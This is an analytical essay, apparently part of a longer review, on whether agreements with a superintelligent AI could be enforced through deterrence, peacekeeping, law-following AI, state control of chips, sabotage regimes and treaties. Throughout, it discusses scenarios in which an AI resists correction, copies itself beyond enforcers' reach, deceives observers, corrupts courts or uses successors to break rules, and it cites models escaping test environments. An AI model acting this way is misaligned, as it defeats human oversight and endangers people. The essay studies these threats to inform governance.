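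A given chance of outright defeat also threatens a wealthier AI with a larger loss, because it would lose everything. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, imagines one that would almost certainly win a war but prefers not to risk it. The AI asks for 99.9% of the reachable universe and leaves people the rest. If the AI would lose everything in defeat and fighting would do it no other harm, giving up 0.1% matches its expected loss from a one-in-a-thousand chance of defeat.

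A thousandth of the reachable universe would be far more than people have ever had, so by Mohseni's standard even this tiny chance might be enough. The proposal itself describes such a deal as a rescue from a catastrophic failure of alignment. But the timing is a problem, because people have their best chance of winning while the AI is still confined to Earth, and most of what it offers them lies far away and in the future. By the time it had to hand over their share, the chance of defeat that persuaded it to make the offer might be gone. It might also want Earth's land and energy most at the beginning, to build what it needed to expand.

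A threat can grow with an AI only if people can keep a large part of the AI's wealth within their reach. Mohseni recommends preserving the ability to impose losses on the AI because it is the only leverage people have left once the AI no longer needs them.

### Would an independent AI leave people alone?

People might not need leverage if the AI did not want to harm them. Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to hurt them. He compares people in that position to today's hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in the way of anyone else's goals, so others have little reason to fight them. That would change if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments and people disliked their policies.

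Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing when bargaining fails if the AI can get what it wants without touching anything they have. But he argues that the AI could harm them without attacking, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. The economics writer Noah Smith is otherwise hopeful about human jobs, but he similarly says that if energy can be turned into computing power, it might be profitable to let people starve and use the energy for more AI.

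Which of them is right depends on whether the AI has a modest goal or one that more resources would always help it achieve. Barnett's example of hunter-gatherers is not entirely reassuring, because farmers and ranchers have often pushed such groups off their land without needing to fear them.

Mohseni has a second reply, which applies even to an AI with a modest goal. Barnett's argument works for people who care only about what they consume, since they are cheap to satisfy. Many people would also want to be able to correct the AI if it went wrong, and any AI with a goal has a reason to resist correction. Let *c* be the weight that people give to control, as against consumption, let *ρ* be the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI, and let *g*, between 0 and 1, be how far the AI would achieve its goal if they left it alone. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power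 and nothing else could make up to people for losing control, they end up better off than before AI only if the weight it gives to their welfare is at least

*ρg* / (*ρg* + *c*).

With *g* at 1 and *c* at 0.3, an AI that people would correct 20% of the time needs a weight of 0.4, and one they would correct 90% of the time needs 0.75. The required weight rises as oversight improves, because an AI that expects people to catch its mistakes gives up more by letting them check. It doesn't rise as the AI becomes more capable.

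## Can legitimacy and law do the work of force?

People who could neither defeat an AI nor ensure that it would lose more than it gained by breaking an agreement might still hope that a respected third party could hold it to the terms. Peacekeepers are the closest real example. Those who patrol between two countries' armies carry light weapons or none, may use force only in self-defence, and stay only while the countries consent. Fortna (2004), in *Interstate Peacekeeping*, asks how they could stop much larger armies. A determined attacker can push past them, and if neither side means to attack, they seem unnecessary.

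Her answer starts from how a cease-fire works. Each side holds its fire because the other would shoot back, but this threat also makes the cease-fire fragile. A patrol that strays over the line can set off retaliation that neither government wanted, and a government that fears a surprise attack may strike first. Peacekeepers can interrupt this escalation even if they could not stop a planned invasion.

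Much of their daily work is keeping small incidents from escalating. They meet local commanders, arrange a halt to the shooting, and persuade both sides to pull back troops dangerously close together. They also investigate complaints, which gives a government an alternative to ignoring a violation or shooting back. After El Salvador and Honduras fought the Football War in 1969, the Organization of American States sent 33 observers and withdrew all but two within six months. It sent observers back when clashes broke out, then withdrew them again by the end of 1971. Serious fighting returned in 1976. Fortna takes this as evidence that the observers had a calming effect, though if observers arrive only at the worst moments, things will often improve whatever they do.

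Peacekeepers can also make each side less uncertain about the other. An army knows when someone has attacked it, but outsiders may not know who started the fighting, and a neutral referee can tell them. A government's decision to accept peacekeepers also gives some evidence of its intentions, because a government planning a surprise attack has more reason to keep them out.

Peacekeepers do less to make an attack harder or more harmful to the attacker. They are physically in the way and may notice preparations, which makes surprise harder. They could also cause the attacker to lose aid or diplomatic support by publicising a breach, but Fortna found little evidence that this happened.

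People and AI might need a referee of this kind. People could mistake a software fault for an attack, or an AI could misread an ordinary power cut, and someone both sides trusted could clear up the mistake without being stronger than either. But Goldstein expects AI systems to act very quickly, so an observer who inspects the site the next morning would be too late.

### How well does peacekeeping work?

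Fortna studied 48 cease-fires between pairs of states from 1946 to 1997. In the raw figures, war resumed more than twice as often where peacekeepers were present. But peacekeepers rarely go where one side has won outright, and outright victories produce the most stable peace. *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, Fortna's companion study of 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars, provides a fairer comparison. Among the civil wars that stopped after 1989 without a clear winner, fighting resumed in eight of the 16 cases without UN peacekeepers and in eight of the 23 with them.

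She then used statistical models to adjust for the war's outcome, its death toll and other things that make peace easier or harder to keep. The last column of this table gives the estimated effect of peacekeepers on the risk that war resumes in any period, if peace has lasted until then.

| Cease-fires | War resumed with peacekeepers | War resumed without | Change in risk after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
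| Between states, 1946–1997 | 18 of 34 | 3 of 14 | More than 85% lower |
| Civil wars, whole period since the Second World War | 16 of 41 | 31 of 74 | About 32% lower, but possibly chance |
| Civil wars, after the Cold War | 11 of 34 | 9 of 21 | Almost 70% lower |

Weapons and troop numbers seemed to matter surprisingly little. In wars between states, unarmed observers lowered the risk by 85% and armed peacekeepers by 90%, and the size of the mission made no significant difference. In civil wars after the Cold War, observers lowered the risk by about 81% and lightly armed forces by about 86%, while missions with authority to impose peace by force lowered it by only 43%. But those last missions all went to wars with at least three factions, and the estimates for separate types of mission come from so few cases that most could be due to chance, so the results don't show that force is counterproductive.

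Other researchers had reached different conclusions. Fortna reports that Suzanne Werner found a higher risk of renewed war between states when third parties enforced the peace, although Werner suspected that they had gone to the most precarious cases. Amitabh Dubey found no significant effect in civil wars. By 2020 there was much more evidence. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed many studies and urged researchers to stop asking whether peacekeeping works and to ask how, when and why. In the United Nations' *Peacekeepers need peacemakers*, the UN's peacekeeping chief, who has an interest in the answer, quotes a stronger claim by the same three scholars, that peacekeeping "works better than anything else experts know." Fortna was partly reviewing her own work, but so many studies with similar findings are hard to dismiss.

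As with Walter's guarantees, statistical adjustment can't fully show whether peacekeepers cause peace or go where leaders already want it. Researchers could separate the two if they found a factor that affected whether peacekeepers arrived but was otherwise unrelated to peace. Fortna looked for one and found none, because most of the reasons for sending peacekeepers also affect how long peace lasts.

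### The limits of consent

A UN force kept the border between Egypt and Israel largely quiet for a decade after the Suez crisis of 1956. It operated only on the Egyptian side, and it had to leave when Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked it to in 1967. Israel read the request as a sign that Egypt was about to attack, and attacked first. Fortna argues that a government that accepts peacekeepers constrains itself but can still remove the constraint, though not in secret.

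Strong parties are also the least likely to let peacekeepers in. After civil wars, missions that needed consent rarely went to countries with large armies. India, Nigeria, Mexico and the Philippines resisted peacekeeping in their own civil wars while taking part in missions elsewhere. Between states, no armed peacekeepers deployed after a war that had threatened one side's survival. Peace between states was more likely to fail when their relative strength changed. An agreement with a superintelligent AI would involve an extremely strong party, a threat to people's survival and a large shift in power, so very few cases in Fortna's data resemble it.

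People might also learn less from an AI's consent to observers than from a government's. Suppose half of all parties to cease-fires are peaceful and half are planning an attack. If all the peaceful ones accept observers and four-fifths of the others refuse, a party that accepts has about an 83% chance of being peaceful. But an AI planning an attack would have no reason to refuse observers it was confident of fooling. If AIs were split evenly too and all of them accepted, the chance that any one was peaceful would stay at 50%.

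Peacekeepers can have leverage without weapons. In *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?*, Matanock and Lichtenheld (2022) examined which UN missions from 1989 to 2012 made political, economic or legal benefits conditional on compliance with the peace process. Those missions had a consistently lower risk of renewed conflict, whether or not they were also authorized to use military force. Military coercion was neither common nor necessary. Like Fortna, Matanock and Lichtenheld could adjust only for the differences between cases that they observed, but their results fit her finding that unarmed missions do well.

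Like Walter's 1997 data, that is encouraging for guarantors with small armies, but it is not evidence that legitimacy replaced force. A government that complies to keep its aid is avoiding a loss, so losing the aid is part of the harm *H* in the deterrence condition. The method works only if outsiders control something the parties want. An AI that produced its own energy and chips would have little use for a loan or a few cabinet seats.

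### Law as a signal

A guarantor needs less strength of its own if many others will act when it calls on them. In an example Goldstein borrows from Schelling, a man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty because its members can't coordinate. He will shoot anyone who charges alone. If all twenty charge together and each bullet stops one person, he can shoot at most six, so the mob wins and each member runs at most a 30% risk of being shot. Charging makes sense only for someone who expects the others to charge too.

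A rule can create that expectation. If everyone knows that the mob will charge when the man crosses a white line, he has a good reason to stay behind it. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) explains limited government in a similar way. A ruler can rob one group of citizens while another keeps supporting him, and citizens who disagree about what counts as an abuse will struggle to resist together. A constitution can mark the limits clearly enough for different groups to react to the same breach.

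Weingast and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to law in general in *What Is Law?* (2012). In their model, buyers can punish a dishonest seller only by boycotting him together, but each buyer has his or her own idea of what counts as cheating. An institution that publicly classifies conduct as acceptable or not gives them a common standard, even if it has no police. Suppose a seller gains 5 by cheating one of two buyers, and each buyer's future business is worth 4 to him. He comes out 1 ahead if only the victim leaves but 3 behind if both do, so a ruling that both buyers will follow is enough to keep him honest.

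Someone still has to announce the breach, and peacekeepers have often failed to do so. In 1965 Pakistan sent guerrillas into Indian-held Kashmir, acting covertly, according to Fortna, because it didn't want to look like the aggressor. UN observers reported the infiltration, and the secretary-general, U Thant, drafted a report. But Pakistan objected and he kept quiet, because his priority was to stop the fighting and he thought that blaming anyone might do more harm than good. Other countries at first condemned India, which had been the first to attack openly across the ceasefire line. Fortna compares the UN of that period to a watchdog that won't bark for fear of offending the robber. An AI could look for similar methods, which would leave people unsure whether it had broken the agreement.

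Even a perfect signal doesn't make the crowd stronger. If the man had 25 bullets and could fire them fast enough, the twenty people could charge at the right moment and all be shot. If each buyer's business were worth only 2 to the seller, he would still be 1 ahead after losing both. Law could help people, governments and friendly AI systems combine against an AI that broke its word, and that might be decisive while they were jointly stronger, but it wouldn't help once the AI outranked all of them together.

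Coordination can also help the AI systems. In Goldstein's use of the example, they are the mob, and he suggests building them to many different designs, which would make it harder for them to act together. Thousands of copies of one model might be able to predict one another's actions without a law or white line.

### Limits that both sides can recognise

Coordination can also matter between enemies. Even in war, each side may prefer to spare cities or avoid certain weapons if the other does the same. Goldstein represents this choice with the following payoffs to one side. The other side's payoffs mirror these.

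| One side's choice | The other side fights a total war | The other side keeps to limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fight a total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Keep to limits | 0 | 0.4 |

Let *r* be the chance that the other side keeps to limits. Restraint is worth 0.4*r*, while total war is worth 0.3*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*), so restraint is better only if *r* is above 0.5. Both sides face this calculation, so each has reason to hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

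Focal points can supply that confidence, because people pick them expecting others to do the same. When people are asked to name the same positive number as a stranger without discussing it, most choose 1. Schelling thought armies find limits in the same way. A shoreline makes a good boundary because everyone can see when someone has crossed it, whereas armies could move a little further past a line halfway across an island each day. The distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons is a useful limit for the same reason.

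Goldstein worries that people and AI would lack such limits. A focal point often depends on symmetry, since a side that crosses a line must expect a reply in kind. This tit for tat has kept many human conflicts limited, but it requires each side to be able to do something similar to what the other did. Armies spare enemy civilians partly to protect their own, whereas an AI may have no civilians, cities or farmland to protect. Biological weapons might not affect it. Its data centres may be inside human cities, where people could hardly attack them without killing other people.

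His remedies would create the missing symmetry. Developers could clearly separate civilian AI systems from military ones, and perhaps give AI systems bodies. People could set aside a territory for them, such as Antarctica, so that both sides had a border to watch. He also adapts to AI a 1955 proposal for nuclear war by the physicist Leo Szilard, which listed a "price" for each act of destruction. Each human city would have a matching cluster of computers, which people would destroy if the AI destroyed the city.

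A border or a price list could plausibly prevent misunderstandings between sides of similar strength, which is the only case Goldstein considers. But this would work only if the AI kept something valuable in Antarctica or in the clusters on the list, and it could quietly make copies elsewhere until neither mattered. The payoffs might also change. If an AI became strong enough to get 0.6 instead of 0.3 from total war against a restrained opponent, it would do better by fighting a total war whatever people did, so it would cross the line even if both sides recognised it.

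### Could an AI obey because it thinks it should?

Hardly any of this involves legitimacy in the strict sense, the belief that a rule ought to be obeyed regardless of fear or gain. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd distinguishes legitimacy from two other reasons for obedience, coercion and self-interest. The seller who fears a boycott obeys out of self-interest, as would an AI that respected human property only to protect its own.

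As an AI grows stronger, it has less to fear from people and less to gain from pleasing them, but a belief that it ought to keep its word could persist. While the AI is too weak to profit from breaking its word, however, fear, self-interest and that belief all produce the same behaviour. People might therefore learn little from years of good conduct about what it would do later.

Legitimacy could help in two ways. If governments and ordinary people believed that an agreement deserved their support, more of them would defend it even when doing so hurt their own interests, which would raise *q*, the chance of a response. If the AI itself believed this, no one would need to respond, but people would be relying on alignment again.

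The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe has proposed one such constraint, which he calls law-following AI. He originally had agreements between human parties in mind. For example, two companies might agree to share the profits from advanced AI so that neither has to cut corners on safety to win a race. One company's AI could later cheat on its behalf, such as by creating a second AI that earned money separately and sent it straight to the shareholders. It might also corrupt the courts. A company that expects this has little reason to sign the agreement.

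Under O'Keefe's proposal, both companies would promise to use only advanced AI systems that obey the law, and would instruct those systems to treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector, sworn to confidentiality, would check the systems during development. If the terms were ambiguous, the interpretation that restricted the AI more would apply. Neither company could use AI to gain an advantage in a dispute unless the other had free and equal access to it, since a company with superhuman AI legal help might win regardless of what it had done.

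O'Keefe and three co-authors developed the idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that governments should require AI agents to rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law, even when the people they work for want them to break those laws. The law could impose duties directly on an AI without giving it the full rights of a person.

In an agreement between people and AI, the AI would be a party rather than just somebody's agent, but the same design could make its promise believable. An AI that would not break a binding agreement for any gain doesn't need to be deterred, so nobody has to be stronger than it. Law also has some advantages over "human values" as a training target. It is written down and public, so both parties could read the same text before signing, and it comes with centuries of decided cases and courts to settle doubtful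 ones.

The inspector's job would be much harder than the lawyer's. Training might fail to instil obedience to law, just as it might fail to instil any other goal, so the inspector would have to establish that an AI that obeyed during testing would keep obeying when it no longer had to. The AI would also have to build the same constraint into every system it made, or it could have a successor break the law for it.

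An AI could also do a great deal of damage without breaking a law. Mohseni worries that AI might outbid people for land and energy, which would involve only ordinary purchases. Legislators could limit such purchases, but an AI that argued better than any human might lawfully persuade them to repeal the limit. Law-following AI would therefore work best if the agreement protected a few essentials, such as people's food supply and their control of elections, with rules that neither side could easily change.

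The AI would have its own reason to want such rules. If only people make the law, they could pass one that takes away whatever the agreement gave the AI, and an AI that obeys every law would obey that one too. Goldstein suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own, partly because democracies almost never go to war with one another. A vote would give AI systems some protection, but if every copy of an AI could vote, AI systems could soon outnumber people. If they had only a few votes, they would have to rely on human voters to keep humanity's side of the agreement.

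## Could states be the enforcer?

A law that protects an AI's vote or people's food supply has little effect unless a government enforces it. States are the obvious candidates because they already enforce laws among people. Their courts can freeze a company's accounts and order it to hand over its computers. Their police can cut the power to a data centre, and their armed forces can destroy one.

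States can also control the chips and data centres that AI systems need. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) points out that a few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips and relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

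These advantages are greatest before a dangerous AI exists. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can then run it. The trained model is a file, about a terabyte for the top open models, and nobody knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy has been deleted. A state can therefore stop a company from training an AI much more reliably than it can punish an AI that has already copied itself.

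### A party to the agreement

In the civil wars Walter studied, the guarantor came from outside, but a government would be on the human side of an agreement between people and AI. An AI that accepted an off-switch in return for its own computing power would have to rely on a human government to stop people from taking that computing power back. The government would then have to rule against humans, and perhaps against itself.

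Courts sometimes rule against their own governments, and the governments often obey. But the people who win those cases are usually citizens, who can vote and whose neighbours might protest on their behalf. An AI might have no vote and no one to protest for it. A foreign state would be more independent than a domestic court. China, for instance, might be willing to punish the United States for breaking an agreement with an American AI. But it would also have good reason to exploit the quarrel, and it would still be on the human side if the dispute became one between AI and people in general.

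### Governments that run on AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his coauthors, raises another difficulty. As Mohseni summarises the argument, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thinking, and automation would end that reliance. A government that needs workers to pay taxes, officials to run its offices and soldiers to obey orders has to keep enough of them content. If AI does all this work, the government can ignore them. This can happen without any AI seizing power, because each replacement of people with AI can look sensible on its own.

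Automation would also weaken a government's ability to enforce rules on AI. Suppose that responding to a breach requires a warning, an analysis, a decision, a working communications link and a force that obeys, and that AI systems run all five. If each has a 90% chance of working when the AI opposes the response, the chance that all five work is 59%. If each has a 70% chance, it falls to 17%. These calculations assume that the five fail independently, but one AI running all of them could block the response at whichever point was easiest.

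Even a government that could still shut down the data centres might not want to. Peter Barnett expects the immediate downsides of restraint to grow as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI. AI companies will also have more money for lobbying, and perhaps persuasive AI to help them. In the earlier deterrence condition, *q*, the chance that a government would act, would fall, while *H*, the harm it could do, would stay the same.

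A government could keep AI out of the chain of people and equipment it would use to shut down data centres. That would protect its ability to act, but the people in the chain might not understand what the AI in the data centres was doing well enough to know when to shut them down.

### How long will states be stronger?

States can almost certainly still overpower any AI that needs a large data centre. Peter Barnett examines how states could lose the ability to restrain AI development and how hard each loss would be to reverse.

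| What governments could lose | How hard it would be to reverse |
|---|---|
| Reliable monitoring of chips, rivals' consent to inspections, or the will to punish violations | Reversible |
| Knowledge of where the chips are, or a chip industry with only a few factories | Difficult |
| The need for huge amounts of computing power to train a dangerous AI | Almost impossible |
| A world in which nobody has yet trained or released such an AI | Almost impossible |

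The third row may matter soonest. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips to train today. If training time stays the same, 16 chips would be enough after about eight years at the slow rate, or just over two at the fast rate. Inspectors can find 100,000 chips, but 16 would fit in an ordinary office. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of computing power at which a policy stops working because breaking the rules takes so little.

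The military options after an AI has escaped are drastic. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics on the ground, and trying to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded.

Barnett advises governments to act early because nobody can predict when the last chance to act will come. That argument could justify almost any restriction at almost any time. It is more persuasive for the modest measures he recommends, such as keeping track of chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do, than for an immediate halt.

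### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might use their present strength against one another's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It argues that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with missiles. A government that expected this would not try to build a superintelligence.

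MAIM's name recalls the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, but MAIM relies on striking before the rival succeeds. It must do so if *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is right that the loser of the race would be unable to strike back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the threat works only if states can see what their rivals are doing and sabotage it. States also need enough time to act between the first clear warning and the arrival of superintelligence.

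Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, using China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that a plan can be likely to fail even when each step is likely to succeed.

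Researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman and colleagues, object that sabotage may not deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and a state that suffers sabotage also loses the project, so it might as well try. This is nearly right. Let *C* be what the attempt costs, *G* the value of winning, and *p* × *q* the chance that rivals notice the attempt and stop it. Trying pays if

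(1 − *pq*)*G* > *C*.

If winning is worth 100 and the attempt costs 20, sabotage deters it only if *pq* is above 0.8. If rivals would also impose a loss of 60 on a state they caught, for example through sanctions, *pq* would only need to be above 0.5. So sabotage deters much better when combined with another punishment.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage is useful even against a state it doesn't deter. The racing state has to spend money on protecting its data centres rather than research, and if it carries on, its rivals learn how aggressive it is.

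Another dispute concerns the red line, the act that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. But companies are automating research gradually, and Delaney points out that a government could add computing power in steps individually too small to provoke an attack. David Abecassis of MIRI fears that autonomous research could produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that vague threats can also deter. The United States has never specified exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. The example is weaker than it looks because autonomous research, unlike the loss of a power grid,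 could begin inside a company without any visible event.

MAIM also becomes more dangerous if data centres become harder to sabotage quietly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, which would be highly unstable. Delaney says MAIM's supporters could therefore choose not to build the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals could keep using cyberattacks. But a data centre left open to foreign hackers would presumably also be easier for an AI to escape from.

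MAIM restrains the governments and companies that build AI, and the AI itself is not a party to the bargain. If MAIM works, no superintelligence exists, so nobody has to enforce an agreement with one.

### Treaties to slow down

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty drafted by four MIRI researchers. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. The treaty would also ban research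 that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating easier to hide. Officials would check compliance with this ban partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would run the system. Other countries that refused to cooperate would face sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project if nothing else worked. The drafters estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

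No one has authority over the two council members in this design. Each would have to punish the other, so the treaty between them would be self-enforcing and would last only while both thought it worth keeping. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a different design from earlier proposals, in which each state would hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and any one state could halt development by withholding its key.

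In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks how long such a bargain could hold. Two countries pause the development of stronger AI but keep adding computing power, so a country that cheated in the second year would advance faster than one that cheated in the first month. The other country would have less time to respond, so deterring cheating would require more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring would cost more than the pause was worth to one of the countries.

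In Gan's example, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it cheated two years later. Cooperation is worthwhile while catching up would take more than 6.89 months, which is the case until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. One detailed plan, from the AI Futures Project, calls for a five-year pause.

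Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario, so the dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is more convincing, and it suggests that a treaty should limit the supply of new chips as well as their use.

Governments have also disagreed about how much inspection to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections could reveal secrets as well as violations. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley adds that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead in AI has little reason to accept any monitoring.

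The country that is behind has the opposite complaint. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "trade throttling" to get both countries to slow down. They wrote in October 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development and unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

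Throttling could add the kind of punishment that sabotage lacks, but it would restrain China rather than an AI, and the threat would be believable only if the United States were willing to lose trade too. The United States could also use the same leverage for other purposes. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American technology controls as caught between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, and judged a middle path more likely than either. If the United States relaxes a control in exchange for something else, it has less left to threaten China with.

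### Why a leading state can't reassure the others

If one state won the race to superintelligence and controlled the system, it might be strong enough to enforce agreements on everyone, including other AI systems. But it would also have what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely. Its rivals would have to decide whether to trust it before it reached that point.

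Patell and Guest explain why the usual ways of showing good intentions work badly here. One is to make a sacrifice that only a peaceful state would be willing to make. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 40 to any leading state, and that dominating the others later is worth another 100 to an aggressive one. A peaceful state would give up as much as 40 to reassure its rivals. An aggressive state would give up as much as 140, because it can dominate the others later only if it survives. It can therefore match any sacrifice the peaceful state would make, so rivals cannot use the sacrifice to tell the two apart.

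A deposit that the state forfeits if it attacks is more promising. The peaceful state expects to get its deposit back, while the aggressive one would lose it, so a deposit worth more than 100 could remove the temptation. But it is hard to find something that valuable that the state could not take back once it dominated everyone. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be enough, because voters might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to.

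The leading state could also try to make domination impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Rivals would have to confirm that the systems they knew about would always refuse and that no others were hidden. Each system would also have to pass the restriction on to any successor it helped design. That might require making AI systems resist changes to their goals, which would make it harder for people to correct a mistake.

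Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a less extreme case, in which rivals doubt that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, that it would use one against them, or that the advantage would last. Several modest measures together might then be enough to prevent an attack. They could keep the peace while the outcome of the race is uncertain, but they do much less for countries that would have to live under the winner.

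### Who would hold the leverage?

Even without a single winner, control of chips would benefit some groups more than others. Mohseni's earlier result was that groups selling the same thing to an AI undercut one another until they gain nothing. The same theorem implies that a group with sole control of something the AI needs can keep its leverage. If an AI would lose 30% of its output without chips that only one government can supply, it would be willing to leave that government up to 30% of all resources, but would have no reason to leave anything to anyone else.

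Mohseni computes an example in which a small group controls such a chokepoint. Even if the AI doesn't care about people at all, the group stays better off than before AI until the AI hardly needs the group. Everyone else needs a well-aligned AI much earlier. Without one, their outcome depends on how the controlling group treats them, which Mohseni describes as "the alignment question, asked of people."

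This is a serious problem for MIRI's council. Two governments could preserve humanity's leverage over AI and keep most of the benefit, while the people of Brazil or Nigeria would have to rely on those governments' goodwill. Giving more countries a seat would share the benefit without weakening the leverage, as long as they bargained as one and none could sell chips on its own. But a larger council would decide more slowly, which is why the drafters want few decision-makers.

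### What governments had agreed by December 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the White House task force in charge of it. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal team to monitor its models' safety and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

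A company that misses these dates faces no penalty under the accord. The companies also hire their own auditors, who may be reluctant to upset a client. Better monitoring could still raise *p*, the chance of detecting a problem, but the accord gives the government no new power to respond to one.

The United States and China promised each other even less in September 2026. Before their summit that month, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that cooperation on the worst risks might be possible. The summit produced an "incident line" for AI emergencies, a two-month extension of a trade truce and a promise to meet again. The economist Alicia García Herrero (2026) concluded in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither government intended to slow down.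 An emergency line could help prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war, much as Fortna's peacekeepers did, but it doesn't require either side to open its data centres to inspectors.

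## Could other AI systems be the enforcer?

Officials may be unable to tell whether a superintelligent AI has broken an agreement, but another AI of similar ability might notice. AI systems could be enforcers in two ways. Many of them, with different goals, could keep order among themselves under a law that also protects people. Or the parties could build a treaty AI, a single system whose job is to enforce their agreement.

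### One law for people and AI

The economist Robin Hanson argued for a shared law in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He had asked his students what sort of robots they would like, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones without values of their own. Hanson thought this was a mistake. He argued that people who had to leave home and choose another country would want one where they could prosper and nobody robbed them. They wouldn't look for one whose inhabitants were stupid and sickly, or choose by studying surveys of the inhabitants' values.

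Hanson argued that once robots are vastly more capable than people, people will be like retirees choosing where to live. They will have few skills to sell and will live on what they own, so they will mainly need neighbours who respect property. He thought people could prosper for a long time if robots kept the peace with them under the same law robots used among themselves. In such a rich world, even a modest income would buy a comfortable life.

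A shared law matters because AI systems could repeal a separate law for people without losing any protection themselves. Under a shared law, an AI that robs people weakens the protection of its own property. Hanson described the effect in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. If most of a society agrees to rob one group, everyone else has to wonder who will be next, which makes the first robbery much less attractive. A group with many ties to the rest of society would also hear about the plan early, and could retaliate against whoever proposed it or suggest another victim. Hanson therefore saw no more reason for robots to exterminate people than for people today to exterminate retirees, as long as robots stay integrated in society and gain power gradually and lawfully.

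Guive Assadi develops this reasoning in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because seizing that wealth would destroy trust in property and ruin the economy. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks took over Russian industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops. The economy collapsed, and Lenin backed away from these policies within a few years.

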